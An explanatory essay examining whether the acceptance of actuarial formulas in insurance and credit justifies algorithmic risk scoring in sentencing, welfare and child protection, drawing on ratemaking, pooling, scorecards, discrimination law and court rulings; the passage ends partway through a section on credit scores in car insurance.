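# From insurance tables to sentencing, welfare and healthcare: the argument from actuarial precedent for algorithmic decisions

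## What actuarial judgment is and how the argument from precedent runs

Actuarial judgment means deciding about a person by a fixed formula or table built from the recorded outcomes of similar people. Insurers use this method to set premiums, and lenders use it to grant or refuse credit. Since the 1920s, researchers and officials have cited these uses as a reason to let formulas decide, or help decide, other questions about people, such as who leaves prison on parole, how long a sentence should run, which families a child protection agency investigates, and who gets a benefit or a medical treatment. The sociologist Ernest Burgess appealed to insurance in 1928 when he proposed a prediction table for parole, and the method is still spreading. *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (Mathematica, 2026) describes a US federal brief that promotes predictive risk models for child welfare agencies,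 along with federal grants to help local agencies build and test them.

The argument from precedent is that people should accept actuarial judgment in new domains, such as sentencing or welfare, because they already accept it in insurance and credit. Whether it succeeds depends on why people tolerate the practice in insurance and whether those reasons also hold in the new domain.

### Actuarial and clinical judgment

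Actuarial judgment is usually contrasted with clinical judgment, which means deciding by combining the facts of a case in one's head. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl illustrated the difference with a life insurance agent. If the agent weighs an applicant's risk factors by personal judgment, he is using the clinical method. If he enters the same factors in a formula, or looks them up in a table that relates them to life expectancy, he is using the actuarial method. The terms describe the method rather than the profession, so a loan officer who sizes up an applicant is judging clinically, and a doctor who reads a survival estimate off a chart is judging actuarially. Dawes, Faust and Meehl required both a procedure fixed in advance and a basis in relations established from data. Software that reproduces an expert's hunches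 is therefore not actuarial, because it meets only the first requirement.

Suppose a parole board has records on 1,000 released prisoners, 200 of whom were young and had several earlier convictions. Police rearrested 80 of those 200 within two years, so a new prisoner with the same traits has a risk score of 40 percent. A risk score is a number, or a category such as "high", that represents how often people with the same recorded traits had a given outcome. Rearrest is the target, the recorded outcome that the formula's builders set out to predict. If the board wants to predict crime but uses rearrest because police records are easy to get, rearrest is also a proxy. The board must still choose a threshold, the level of predicted risk at which it acts. With a threshold of 30 percent, it keeps the whole group in prison. If the next 200 such prisoners resemble the last, 120 of them will be false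 positives, even if the arithmetic is correct. A false positive is someone whom the board treats as if they would be rearrested, but who would not have been.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Insurers and lenders decide about people by formula, and that is acceptable.
2. The decision in the new domain is also a forecast about a person.
3. Formulas forecast at least as well as the officials who make that decision now.
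4. So deciding by formula is acceptable in the new domain too.

In writing about sentencing, the argument relies mostly on steps 2 and 3. In *Punishing Risk*, Collins (2018) summarized the proponents' position that judges already predict who will reoffend and that actuarial tools only help them do it better. *Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019) reports the same reasoning, along with the claim that the tools may also serve a humane purpose by cutting needless imprisonment.

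The precedent in step 1 is often closer to the new use than insurance is. *Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, describes judges asking whether instruments "used so effectively by community corrections", the agencies that supervise offenders outside prison, might also serve at sentencing. Each domain that adopts formulas can thus become the precedent for the next. *Should We Risk-Adjust Parole Decisions the Way We Risk-Adjust Health Insurance Premiums?*, a blog post from the think tank NCPA, moves from health insurance to parole and then to sentencing, asking readers who answer yes whether initial sentences should be risk-adjusted too. But a resemblance at each link does not establish one between the first domain and the last. Parole may be like insurance in one respect and sentencing like parole in another, while sentencing is like insurance in neither.

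Much of the disagreement is about step 2. A sentence is partly a forecast, but Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, count at least seven rationales for punishment, including retribution and rehabilitation, and a dangerousness score serves only the aim of keeping dangerous people off the streets. They worry that this aim will crowd out the others because it has a score. *Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* goes further and argues that sentencing tools change the social concepts people use to understand punishment. If that is right, a court's adoption of a tool may itself make step 2 truer, but this would not be a good reason for having adopted the tool.

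Child protection shows a different gap in step 2. In *Actuaries, keeping children safe?*, the Australian actuaries Lessing and Marwick describe their skills as "portable" and see "many parallels" between an insurance company and a child protection system. Handling a claim resembles handling a report of abuse. Both organizations have to match staff to workload and keep within a budget, and both may save money later by paying for prevention now. These parallels are fair, but the two actuaries used them to forecast the volume of referrals in different places and to work out how many cases a caseworker could carry. Those are totals, which insurers are good at predicting because they pool risks, combining many separate ones so that the average loss becomes predictable even though no single loss is. A sound forecast of how many families in a district will need help does not settle whether anyone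 should judge a particular family by its score. Lessing and Marwick say they do not mean to replace caseworkers, though they also mention actuarial tools that support staff in assessing individual reports.

Step 3 is comparative, so a mediocre formula can satisfy it if officials do worse. *Risk Assessment at Sentencing* cites research in which statistical assessment outperforms even trained experts. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put the typical deployed model at an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who did not; random guessing gives 0.5.) They ask how high the AUC must be before anyone may use the model, and admit that there is no easy answer.

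They also object to comparing a formula with a lone decision-maker. Hiring, credit and admissions decisions are rarely left to one person's discretion. Because individual judgment is opaque and biased, organizations surround these decisions with rules, duties to give reasons and ways to challenge mistakes. Evidence that a formula beats a lone official therefore does not show that it beats an official working within those protections, and adopting the formula may displace the protections.

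### Two versions of the argument

The argument from precedent is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form: S is similar to T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T has Q too, or something like it. The premises never guarantee the conclusion, and how well they support it depends on what connects the shared features to Q.

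A line of British cases, which the encyclopedia also uses, shows how this works for legal precedents. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because she had no chance to examine the contents. A court later applied the principle to engineers whose negligent repair brought down a lift. It did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane looks more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the precedent applied only where its ground did, regardless of physical resemblance. Extending the insurance precedent likewise requires establishing what made the practice succeed, or made it tolerable, and then whether the new domain has it.

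The argument from precedent comes in two forms, which the words "succeed" and "tolerable" point to. It can be an inductive analogy, which predicts a result from the observed features of a real case, or an a priori analogy, which holds that relevantly similar cases should be treated alike. The philosopher Trudy Govier draws this distinction in *Analogies and Missing Premises* (1989).

The evidential version of the argument is that the actuarial method works in insurance, so it will work in the new domain. This is a prediction that data can refute. The record of life insurers is a reason to test a parole formula, but it adds almost no further evidence once someone has validated the formula by testing its predictions on parolees whose data were not used to build it.

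According to the normative version, people accept the method in insurance, so they have no ground to object to it in the new domain. Its conclusion is a decision about how to treat a case, which no later observation will prove true or false. In this kind of argument, the case used for comparison can be imaginary. Govier's example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist, who needs another person's body for life support. Thomson used him to argue about what a pregnant woman owes a fetus.

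The normative version is strong against the common complaint that a formula judges people by what others did. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a skilled driver who faces a high premium because he owns a bright red sports car, a type that crashes often. He may feel that the insurer has not treated him as an individual, but the insurer cannot forecast his accidents without comparing him to somebody. If he installs a device that records his driving, the insurer still compares his data with other drivers' data, only in more detail. So anyone who rejects all judgment by comparison has to reject car insurance as well as risk scores in court.

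A critic can therefore resist the argument either by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases or by objecting to the insurance practice as well. Legislators have sometimes objected to insurance practices, so the acceptance that step 1 relies on already has exceptions. Many US states, for example, limit how far car insurers may count misfortunes such as the death of a spouse, even where these help predict claims.

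The two versions are easy to confuse because "acceptable" in step 1 can mean either "successful" or "tolerated". A proponent who answers a complaint about fairness with accuracy figures has switched from the second sense to the first. Accuracy is relevant to both versions, since no one has to defer to a formula that does not predict, but it settles only the evidential one.

### Which kind of automation the precedent covers

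Much of what people call algorithmic decision making is not actuarial, so insurance is no precedent for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation by where the rule comes from.

In one kind of automated decision, people write the rule and software carries it out. Many government agencies determine eligibility for benefits this way. Typically, these systems fail because the code is faulty, programmers settle ambiguities that policymakers left open, or forms have no room for an unforeseen fact. For example, one system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee. Insurance loss tables provide no evidence about whether a program carries out a statute correctly or whether the statute is any good.

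A second kind of algorithm imitates past human decisions. An essay-grading program, for example, learns from the marks that teachers gave to earlier essays. It may be more consistent than the teachers, but its builders have checked it only against the teachers' opinions, and no later event shows whether those opinions were right. It may also give similar marks for worse reasons, such as the use of long words. In Dawes, Faust and Meehl's terms, such a program automates clinical judgment.

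The third kind, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization, is the only one in which the builders choose a target and let the data determine which traits count and by how much. Lending based on the repayment histories of earlier borrowers is one of their examples, and the insurer in the sports car example works the same way. The insurance precedent is relevant only to this kind. Even so, adopting predictive optimization changes what people argue about. If a college that used to debate how much grades, leadership or hardship should count starts admitting students by predicted grades, the only large question left to argue about is whether grades are the right target.

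The boundary between imitation and prediction is also blurry. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that where no objective record of the outcome exists, a formula that seems to predict an event is copying human judgment. Rearrest data, for example, unlike a life insurer's record of deaths, reflects whom the police chose to arrest as well as how the person behaved, so a formula trained on it partly forecasts behavior and partly imitates police decisions.

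### The portability trap

Even a formula of the right kind may not suit its new setting. Selbst and colleagues coined the term "portability trap" for the failure to see that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They trace it to computer science's preference for reusable code. Machine learning classifies problems by the form of the task, so predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee all count as the same problem of sorting people into two classes. Developers can use the same software for all three because they have already left out whatever distinguishes a court from a bank.

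The details a tool leaves out can decide whether it does any good. A false positive in a résumé screen leads an employer to interview a weak candidate, but in criminal justice it can keep someone locked up. The form of the task does not show that difference. Selbst and colleagues argue that techniques for adapting a model to new data also miss it, because these techniques represent a change of context only as a change in the statistics of traits and outcomes. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed there. The engineers had assumed different electrical fittings and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for power.

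Proponents of the argument from precedent usually carry over a method and its good reputation from insurance, rather than a finished tool such as a mortality table. The trap applies to the reputation as much as to code, because insurers earned it under particular arrangements. Still, the idea is a warning and cannot by itself show that a given transfer fails, since contexts always differ somehow. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed the search for differences a little by looking for neglected context at four levels: the algorithm, its daily operation, the organization and the surrounding institutions. These levels suggest where differences may lie, but judging the argument from insurance also requires knowing which differences matter.

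### Five conditions

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold that when a decision matters to someone's life chances, the decision maker must explain how the prediction target relates to goals that everyone concerned can agree on, validate the system's accuracy, and allow recourse. They relax these demands for credit card fraud detection. US rules cap a customer's liability at $50 under certain conditions, so the bank pays for most errors and can reasonably run its model without a procedure for contesting it. The example suggests that an assessment should also consider who bears the losses from mistakes, and that strength on this point can make up for weakness on another. The assessment should also consider whether anyone notices the mistakes, since a formula that passed its tests can become inaccurate as the population changes.

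That makes five conditions to look for in insurance and credit, and then in each new domain:

1. **Tested accuracy.** Somebody has validated the formula on people like those whom officials will now judge by it.
2. **An agreed target.** The people affected, as well as the decision maker, can accept that the recorded outcome is the one that matters.
3. **Errors that come to light.** The decision maker finds out when a forecast was wrong. A parole board that refuses release never learns whether the prisoner would have offended. This is the problem of selective labels, the gap in the data that arises when a decision prevents anyone from observing whether it was correct.
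4. **Errors that can be absorbed.** The cost of a wrong forecast falls on someone able to bear it, such as a bank or a large pool of policyholders, or is small enough for the individual to bear.
5. **Consent or a chance to contest.** The person agreed to the terms and could have gone elsewhere, or can challenge the facts and the result.

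## How insurers and lenders turn records into decisions

Unlike a soup company, an insurer has to set a price before it knows what its product will cost. The cost of a fire policy, for example, depends on whether the house burns down. Insurers therefore estimate costs from the records of earlier policies. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, describes how insurers do this for home, car and liability insurance.

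### From claims to premiums

The insurer starts by counting. In one of Werner and Modlin's examples, 2 million policies produce 100,000 claims in a year, at a total cost of $300 million. The frequency of claims is 5 percent and the average claim is $3,000, so the average loss per policy is $150. The insurer then sorts its policies into classes, using traits such as the age of a driver or the construction of a house, and repeats the calculation for each class. To each class's expected loss it adds a loading, which covers expenses, profit and a margin for bad years:

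premium = probability of loss × size of loss + loading

After the policies expire, the insurer compares claims with premiums. If it collected $400 million in premiums and paid $300 million in claims, the remaining $100 million had to cover everything else. If that was too little, the insurer revises its rates. Actuaries use past claims only as evidence about future ones, so they adjust them for inflation or a change in the law, and they do not raise premiums to recover the company's losses from last year.

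An agent or a computer prices a policy mechanically, by applying a manual's multipliers to its base rate. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) warns readers not to mistake the manual's precision for accuracy, because the people who make it estimate the rates using both statistics and professional judgment, and only the actual losses show how good those estimates were.

### Pooling

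Suppose that each of 10,000 householders has a 1 percent chance of losing 100,000 in a year. The expected loss is 1,000 each, although nobody will lose 1,000; each householder will lose either nothing or 100,000. The standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their average, is, for one policy,

100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9,950

or almost ten times the expected loss. If an insurer covers *n* of these householders and their losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is 9,950 / √*n*. For 10,000 policies that is about 100. The insurer expects 100 claims, and in about nineteen years out of twenty it will receive between 80 and 120.

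*Risk and Insurance* (Anderson and Brown, 2005), a study note for the Society of Actuaries, uses a loading of 30 percent as an example, which would make the premium here 1,300. Claims would then exceed premiums only if more than 130 houses were lost, about three standard deviations above the expected number. An insurer with just 100 policies at the same price would collect 130,000. Two or more claims would ruin it, and that would happen in about one year in four. Householders are willing to pay more than their expected loss because a fixed bill of 1,300 replaces the risk of a loss they could not afford.

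The insurer can thus forecast about 100 claims without knowing who will make them. About 9,900 householders will pay premiums and receive no money, but charging them is not a mistake, because they are covered all year against a loss that could happen. The 1 percent figure need not be any householder's actual risk. If half the householders have a risk of 0.5 percent and the other half 1.5 percent, the insurer still expects 100 claims and the spread around that number hardly changes, so it can forecast its total bill equally well without knowing which half anyone belongs to.

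All this depends on losses being independent. Anderson and Brown give the example of insuring every store in one area against fire, which an insurer would avoid because a fire in one store could spread to the others. Even a correlation of only 0.01 between the losses on any two of the 10,000 policies would raise the standard deviation of the average loss from 100 to about 1,000, and selling more policies would barely reduce it.

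Pooling also does not correct a wrong estimate, because it evens out chance variation but not an error that affects every policy in the same direction. If the true risk is 1.5 percent for everyone, the insurer should expect 150 claims, which cost more than it has collected, and a larger pool only makes the shortfall more certain.

### Why insurers sort people into classes

A mixed pool is as predictable as a sorted one, so insurers sort people mainly because they compete with each other. Suppose an insurer, ignoring the loading, charges all 10,000 householders 1,000. The low-risk half, with an expected loss of 500 each, pay 500 too much, and the high-risk half, with an expected loss of 1,500 each, pay 500 too little. A rival that can tell the two groups apart offers the low-risk householders a policy for 500. If half of them accept, the average expected loss among the remaining 7,500 people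 is 1,167, and the first insurer loses money at its old price. When it raises the price, more low-risk customers leave, until it covers only high-risk householders at 1,500 each.

Adverse selection occurs when people at high risk join or stay in a pool whose price ignores their risk, while people at low risk stay out. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, calls the resulting sequence of departures and price rises the adverse selection spiral. The spiral can also happen without a rival insurer if low-risk people decide to go uninsured.

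Werner and Modlin calculate how fast the spiral might run. In their example, two companies each insure 25,000 high-risk customers, who cost $230 a year, and 25,000 low-risk customers, who cost $130. One company charges each group its cost, and the other charges everyone $180. If one customer in ten shops around each year and picks the lower price, the company with the single price loses $250,000 in the first year and has to raise its price to $185. By the fifth year it charges $197.20 and is still losing money, and high-risk customers make up 70 percent of its business.

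Customers may not know or care much what other companies charge, which slows adverse selection. According to *Better Together?* (2021), adverse selection has been a less serious threat to insurance markets in practice than the theory suggests. Some insurers also operate without risk-based prices. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes community rating in Australia, where private health insurers have had to set premiums without regard to age, health or past claims since 1953. This rule stops rivals from luring away healthy customers by offering them lower prices, though healthy people may still choose not to buy insurance.

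The Australian case matters for the argument from precedent because it shows that pooling risk and classifying individuals are separate practices. Pooling makes an insurer's forecasts dependable even when the insurer does not assess each person's risk. Insurers classify individuals mostly to keep competitors from taking their low-risk customers, and partly to reward customers who take care. A parole board or a welfare agency has no such competitors, so it would need a different reason to classify people.

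Classification by itself also leaves the total loss unchanged. In the example, expected losses add up to 10 million whether the insurer uses one class or two. Adding the second class only moves 500 a year from each low-risk householder's bill to a high-risk householder's. As *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) explains, insurers still pool risks within each class, and no class is perfectly uniform, so a competitor can always look for a further split. With perfect foresight, the 100 householders about to have a loss would each face a premium of 100,000, everyone else would pay nothing, and there would be no insurance left to sell.

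Insurers can't keep dividing people into smaller classes, because small classes provide too little data. If 100 people each have a 1 percent annual risk of a claim, the class will have no claims in more than a third of years, so its record is a poor guide to its true rate. Werner and Modlin therefore tell actuaries to balance making the people in a class similar against having enough of them for a stable estimate. The traits that define a class must also be cheap to check and hard to fake. For example, a surgeon's skill surely affects the risk of a malpractice claim, but insurers cannot measure it objectively, so they use board certification, years of experience and earlier claims.

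Redrawing risk classes can shift costs between social groups as well as between individuals. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) shows that when groups protected by discrimination law are spread unevenly across risk levels, merging classes changes their average premiums by different amounts. Disputes over which traits insurers may use are therefore partly about who should bear the cost of other people's risks.

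### How a credit scorecard works

Lenders adopted formulas later than insurers did. *Classification situations* (Fourcade and Healy, 2013) describes how bank and store credit officers used to judge applicants clinically, by meeting them in person, assessing their appearance, manner and conversation, and listening to local gossip. Their rule of thumb was the "three C's" of character, capacity and capital.

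Durand (1941) made an early attempt to check such judgments against records in *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing*, a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He collected samples of loans that had gone well or badly and compared the borrowers. Those whose loans had gone well were more likely to have long employment and a bank account, as lenders would have guessed. But women were better risks than men, which puzzled several credit executives. Income was unrelated to repayment in most of the samples of cash loans, and Durand suspected this was partly because lenders had already turned away people with very low incomes. He combined the traits into formulas, but thought lenders could use them only to reject more applicants after their usual screening, since his data included nobody they had refused.

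Fair, Isaac, a small California company founded by two operations researchers, produced the first commercial scorecards in 1958. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, recounts that the company wrote to fifty large lenders and received one reply, from the finance company American Investment. To build a scorecard, an analyst traveled to the lender's branches and photographed the files of good and bad borrowers. Each file had to describe the applicant at the time of the loan and show how the loan turned out. Lenders disagreed about what counted as bad. It could mean one missed payment, two in a year, or three months without paying, so company policy determined what the formula predicted.

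Clerks scored applicants by adding points on the card, because they could not be expected to multiply. Suppose a lender has had ten good borrowers for every bad one, and 60 percent of the good borrowers had a bank account, compared with 30 percent of the bad ones. An account then doubles the odds of repayment, from 10 to 1 to 20 to 1. Holding the same job for five years also doubles the odds if 50 percent of good borrowers and 25 percent of bad ones had done so. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Suppose the average applicant starts at 100 and each doubling of the odds is worth 20 points. Having an account then adds 20 points and lacking one subtracts 16, while a long job adds 20 and the lack of one subtracts 12.

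| Applicant | Score | Good borrowers per bad one | Share who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and long job | 140 | 40 | 2% |
| Account only | 108 | 13 | 7% |
| Long job only | 104 | 11 | 8% |
| Neither | 72 | 4 | 21% |

The example treats the two traits as unrelated, but people with steady jobs are more likely to have bank accounts. A proper scorecard has to correct for this overlap to avoid counting the same advantage twice. Real scorecards also use more traits and finer steps.

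The lender must still choose a threshold, which the industry calls a cut-off. If it makes 100 on a good loan and loses 1,000 on a bad one, it needs at least ten good borrowers for each bad one to break even, so it should refuse anyone who scores below 100. This rule excludes only applicants with neither trait, but 79 percent of those applicants would have repaid and are therefore false positives. The cut-off depends on the lender's profits and losses as much as on borrowers' reliability, and it would fall if the lender could charge more. Durand recognized this in 1941, when he wrote that the real problem was to find which of the poorer classes were unprofitable at prevailing rates. According to Poon, managers could use a scorecard either to reduce defaults while lending as much as before or to lend more at the same default rate.

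Lenders were slow to adopt statistical grading. *Measuring Risk on Consumer Instalment Credit*, a 1964 article, reported that they widely recognized its advantages but made little use of it. Fair, Isaac at first built a new scorecard for each client, at about $32,000 each, because its tests had shown that a model of one lender's customers did not suit another's. An applicant therefore had a different risk score at each lender.

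That changed in the 1980s, when the company began to score the files of credit bureaus, firms that collect repayment records from many lenders and sell reports on borrowers. The historian Josh Lauer, in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms and how they became the lender standard*, traces the bureaus' data networks back to the late 19th century. In 1995 the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided that every mortgage application needed the borrower's FICO score, as Fair, Isaac called its bureau scores. Fair, Isaac had built new models for this general score from samples of the bureaus' own data, rather than applying an old scorecard to new lenders. The score's history therefore supports extending a method to new people only after fitting it to their records.

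### Refusal and price

Lenders pool risks too. Durand noted that they make enough small loans to spread the risk easily, and that their charges cover the expected losses. But this pooling protects the lender. A borrower who defaults still owes the money, whereas an insurer pays the householder when a house burns down. The high-risk householder who pays 1,500 also gets the same cover as a neighbor who pays 500, but an applicant below the lender's cut-off gets no loan and no share of the interest from the lender's other loans. This includes the 79 percent of refused applicants who would have repaid.

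Fourcade and Healy distinguish boundary classifications, which determine who is let into a market, from within-market classifications, which set the terms for people inside it. This distinction does not exactly match the one between lending and insurance. Some car insurers refuse drivers with two convictions for drunk driving, and many lenders now charge people with lower scores a higher rate instead of turning them away. Fourcade and Healy find that in the United States, the share of the poorest fifth of households with a bank account or something similar rose from 56 to 75 percent between 1989 and 2007, while the gap between the interest rates paid by borrowers with high and low scores widened greatly.

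A small forecasting error changes an insurance premium slightly but can reverse a lending decision. If an insurer puts a householder's risk at 1.1 percent when it is 1 percent, the householder pays 100 a year too much. If a lender's cut-off is 100 points and an error lowers an applicant's score to 99, the applicant gets no loan. Decisions about whether to release a prisoner or investigate a family are also all-or-nothing.

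## What made insurance and credit scoring acceptable

People have fought over the formulas used in insurance and credit for more than a century, and legislators and courts have banned some of them even though their predictions were accurate. The argument from precedent starts from the claim that people accept these formulas, but they accept them today in the form that survived those disputes, together with the rules that came out of them.

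### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

Insurers usually defend risk-based prices by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that each person should pay in proportion to the loss expected from people with the same recorded traits. By this principle, the low-risk householders in the earlier example should not have to subsidize the high-risk ones, regardless of why the second group's houses are riskier.

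The rival view treats insurance as a form of solidarity. People pay into a common fund so that the lucky cover the losses of the unlucky, and the fund is partly meant to transfer money from low-risk to high-risk members. Barbara Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) links this view in the United States to mutual aid societies and fraternal organizations. In the early twentieth century, companies that priced by risk worked to discredit these competitors.

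Most states also passed laws in that period against "unfair discrimination" in property and casualty insurance, meaning prices that did not reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. Kiviat explains that these laws grew out of insurers' efforts to stop one another from cutting prices ruinously. Regulators and actuaries only later came to see the laws as a way to treat customers fairly.

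Actuarial fairness also leaves open which traits an insurer should record, because the insurer can apply the principle only after choosing them. If the insurer records nothing about its householders, each has an expected loss of 1,000, and a flat price satisfies the principle as well as separate prices do. Competition pushes insurers to record more, but somebody still has to decide which traits are off limits.

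### Race-based rates and redlining

Around 1880, actuaries at the life insurer Prudential noticed that Black policyholders had a higher mortality rate than white policyholders, who paid the same premiums for the same coverage. In *Equations and Inequality*, a review of the historian Benjamin Wiggins's book on race and risk assessment, Lynch points out that most Black Americans at the time had lived in slavery or had parents who had, and that the hardship shortened their lives. In 1881 Prudential cut the benefits it paid on Black policyholders' lives by a third and left their premiums unchanged.

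Some states banned race-based life insurance prices as early as the 1880s. *Calculating Race* (Wiggins, 2020) traces Prudential's battles with state regulators. In 1896 the company's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, which presented Black Americans' higher mortality as a sign of racial inferiority. According to a Casualty Actuarial Society timeline, large insurers did not retire their race-based mortality tables until the 1960s, and tables for small companies existed into the 1980s.

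The legal scholar Mary Heen traces this practice from the years after the Civil War, when agents sold small policies door to door to poor families who feared a pauper's burial, to the lawsuits that ended it. In one settlement, reported in 2002, Prudential paid individual policyholders and gave $500,000 each to the United Negro College Fund and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

Prudential's race-based rates were wrong because they charged people for the effects of harm that others had done to them. The company could still have defended the rates as actuarially fair, since mortality did differ by race. Life insurance became more acceptable when insurers stopped using race, even though race helped predict deaths.

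In redlining, lenders and insurers refused to serve whole districts, typically those with many Black residents. The name refers to 1930s maps on which a US federal agency colored the supposedly worst districts red. Congress banned racial discrimination in housing in 1968, but Wriggins (2022) finds that insurance reforms did not end redlining. Home and car insurers moved from openly excluding people by race to using algorithms and credit scores that do not mention race. Wriggins adds that no federal law directly bans race discrimination in car insurance, which Congress has largely left to the states. Birnbaum (2020), in *Addressing Systemic Racism in Insurance*, quotes a typical compromise from a rating law, which lets insurers classify risks by any difference with a probable effect on losses, except race, creed, national origin or religion.

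A formula can still use a banned trait indirectly. Suppose that 10 percent of drivers in group A and 20 percent in group B make a claim each year, whatever their credit scores. Each group has 1,000 drivers, but 800 in group B have low scores, compared with 200 in group A. Then 18 percent of all low scorers will make a claim, compared with 12 percent of high scorers. An insurer that knows only the scores can use them to predict claims, but only because low scorers are more likely to belong to group B.

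*Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*, a 2020 law review article, proposes letting people sue over a pricing factor that harms a protected group. The insurer would have a defense if the factor still predicted claims after controlling for the prohibited traits. The credit score in the example would fail this test, but a factor could pass and still reflect past exclusion. In 2020, 74.5 percent of non-Hispanic white households in the United States owned their homes, compared with 44.1 percent of Black households, according to *Approaches to Address Racial Bias in Financial Services* (2022). If homeowners of every race make fewer claims, a discount for them would pass the test and still go mostly to white households.

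### When a true difference is not enough

In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the use of an undisputed prediction that women live longer than men on average. The city's Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Because women's longer average lifespan made their pensions cost more, the department took 14.84 percent more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension.

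The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex, and the Court emphasized the word "individual". Many women die sooner than the average man, and these women had taken home smaller paychecks without getting anything in return. The Court held that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify disadvantaging a person it does not fit.

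The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. The Court answered that group insurance involves many subsidies, since the healthy pay for the sick and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. It thought "nothing more than habit" made one subsidy seem less fair than another. The subsidy here would have been small. If a man's pension cost 100 and a woman's 114.84, an equal contribution would be about 102.50, so men would pay 2.5 percent more and women 11 percent less. Because the department deducted contributions from every paycheck, men could not leave for a cheaper fund and start an adverse selection spiral.

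Taken literally, the Court's reasoning would rule out all insurance pricing, since every risk class contains people who do not fit its average. The Court avoided this result by applying the reasoning only to employers and only to traits that Congress had listed, and wrote that it did not mean to "revolutionize the insurance and pension industries". An employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where a woman might get a smaller monthly payment for the same money. The Court narrowed this exception in *Arizona v. Norris* (1983), which barred employers from offering plans that pay women less each month for the same contributions. But private insurers could still use the same mortality tables with their own customers. Whether a prediction was acceptable therefore depended on who used it and for what, as well as on its accuracy.

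European law went further. A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but it let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made one for life insurance, and the consumer organization Test-Achats challenged it. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) struck down the clause that allowed such exceptions, effective December 21, 2012.

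The Council of the European Union, which had adopted the directive, argued that men and women with different risks were not in comparable situations, so insurers could treat them differently. The Court replied that the directive treated them as comparable, and that an exception with no end date worked against the directive's purpose. The Court faulted lawmakers for contradicting their own rule. It did not establish that statistics can never justify different prices, so its reasoning is narrower than the ruling's reputation suggests.

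Advocate General Juliane Kokott (2010), the Court's adviser, had made a broader argument in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*. She accepted that insurers have to judge people by groups, but thought they were using sex as a substitute for things that affect risk more directly, such as work, diet and smoking. Sex is easier to record, but she did not think this convenience justified using it. She added that nobody would let a health insurer set premiums by skin color on the ground that the risk of skin cancer varies with it.

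The European insurers' federation objected that the price differences rested on solid actuarial evidence and warned that some groups would pay more, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). Both points are compatible with Kokott's position. She also expected some people's premiums to rise, but thought lower premiums for the other sex would normally balance the increases.

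### What lenders owe applicants

The main US rules on credit scoring date from the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Lenders may not use sex even where doing so would help women, so a lender today could not apply Durand's finding that women were better risks than men.

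Age is a partial exception, because US law lets lenders use it more freely in a tested formula than in a loan officer's judgment. The regulation that implements the act allows a lender to count age as a predictive factor only in a scoring system built from the records of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants by accepted statistical methods. The lender must validate the system and revalidate it periodically, and it may not mark down applicants aged 62 or older for their age.

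Applicants who are refused credit are also entitled to the specific reasons. A lender using the scorecard described earlier would have to mention the missing bank account and the short time in the job, not just say that a score of 72 was too low. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, people can see their credit bureau files and dispute errors, which the bureau must then investigate.

These duties make the use of a score visible, but they do not require a lender to explain why a trait predicts default or to change a decision that rests on correct data. Congress later extended the notice requirement to insurers that raise prices because of a credit record, and Kiviat argues that this helped start the next dispute.

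### Credit scores in car insurance

US car insurers began using credit scores to choose and price customers in the early 1990s. To find out what people objected to, Kiviat studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the debates that followed among regulators, state legislators and members of Congress. Most regulators agreed within a few years that the scores predicted claims, but the debate continued for decades because they also wanted to know why. Their agreement might have been enough to end the debate, since actuarial fairness was already part of insurance law.

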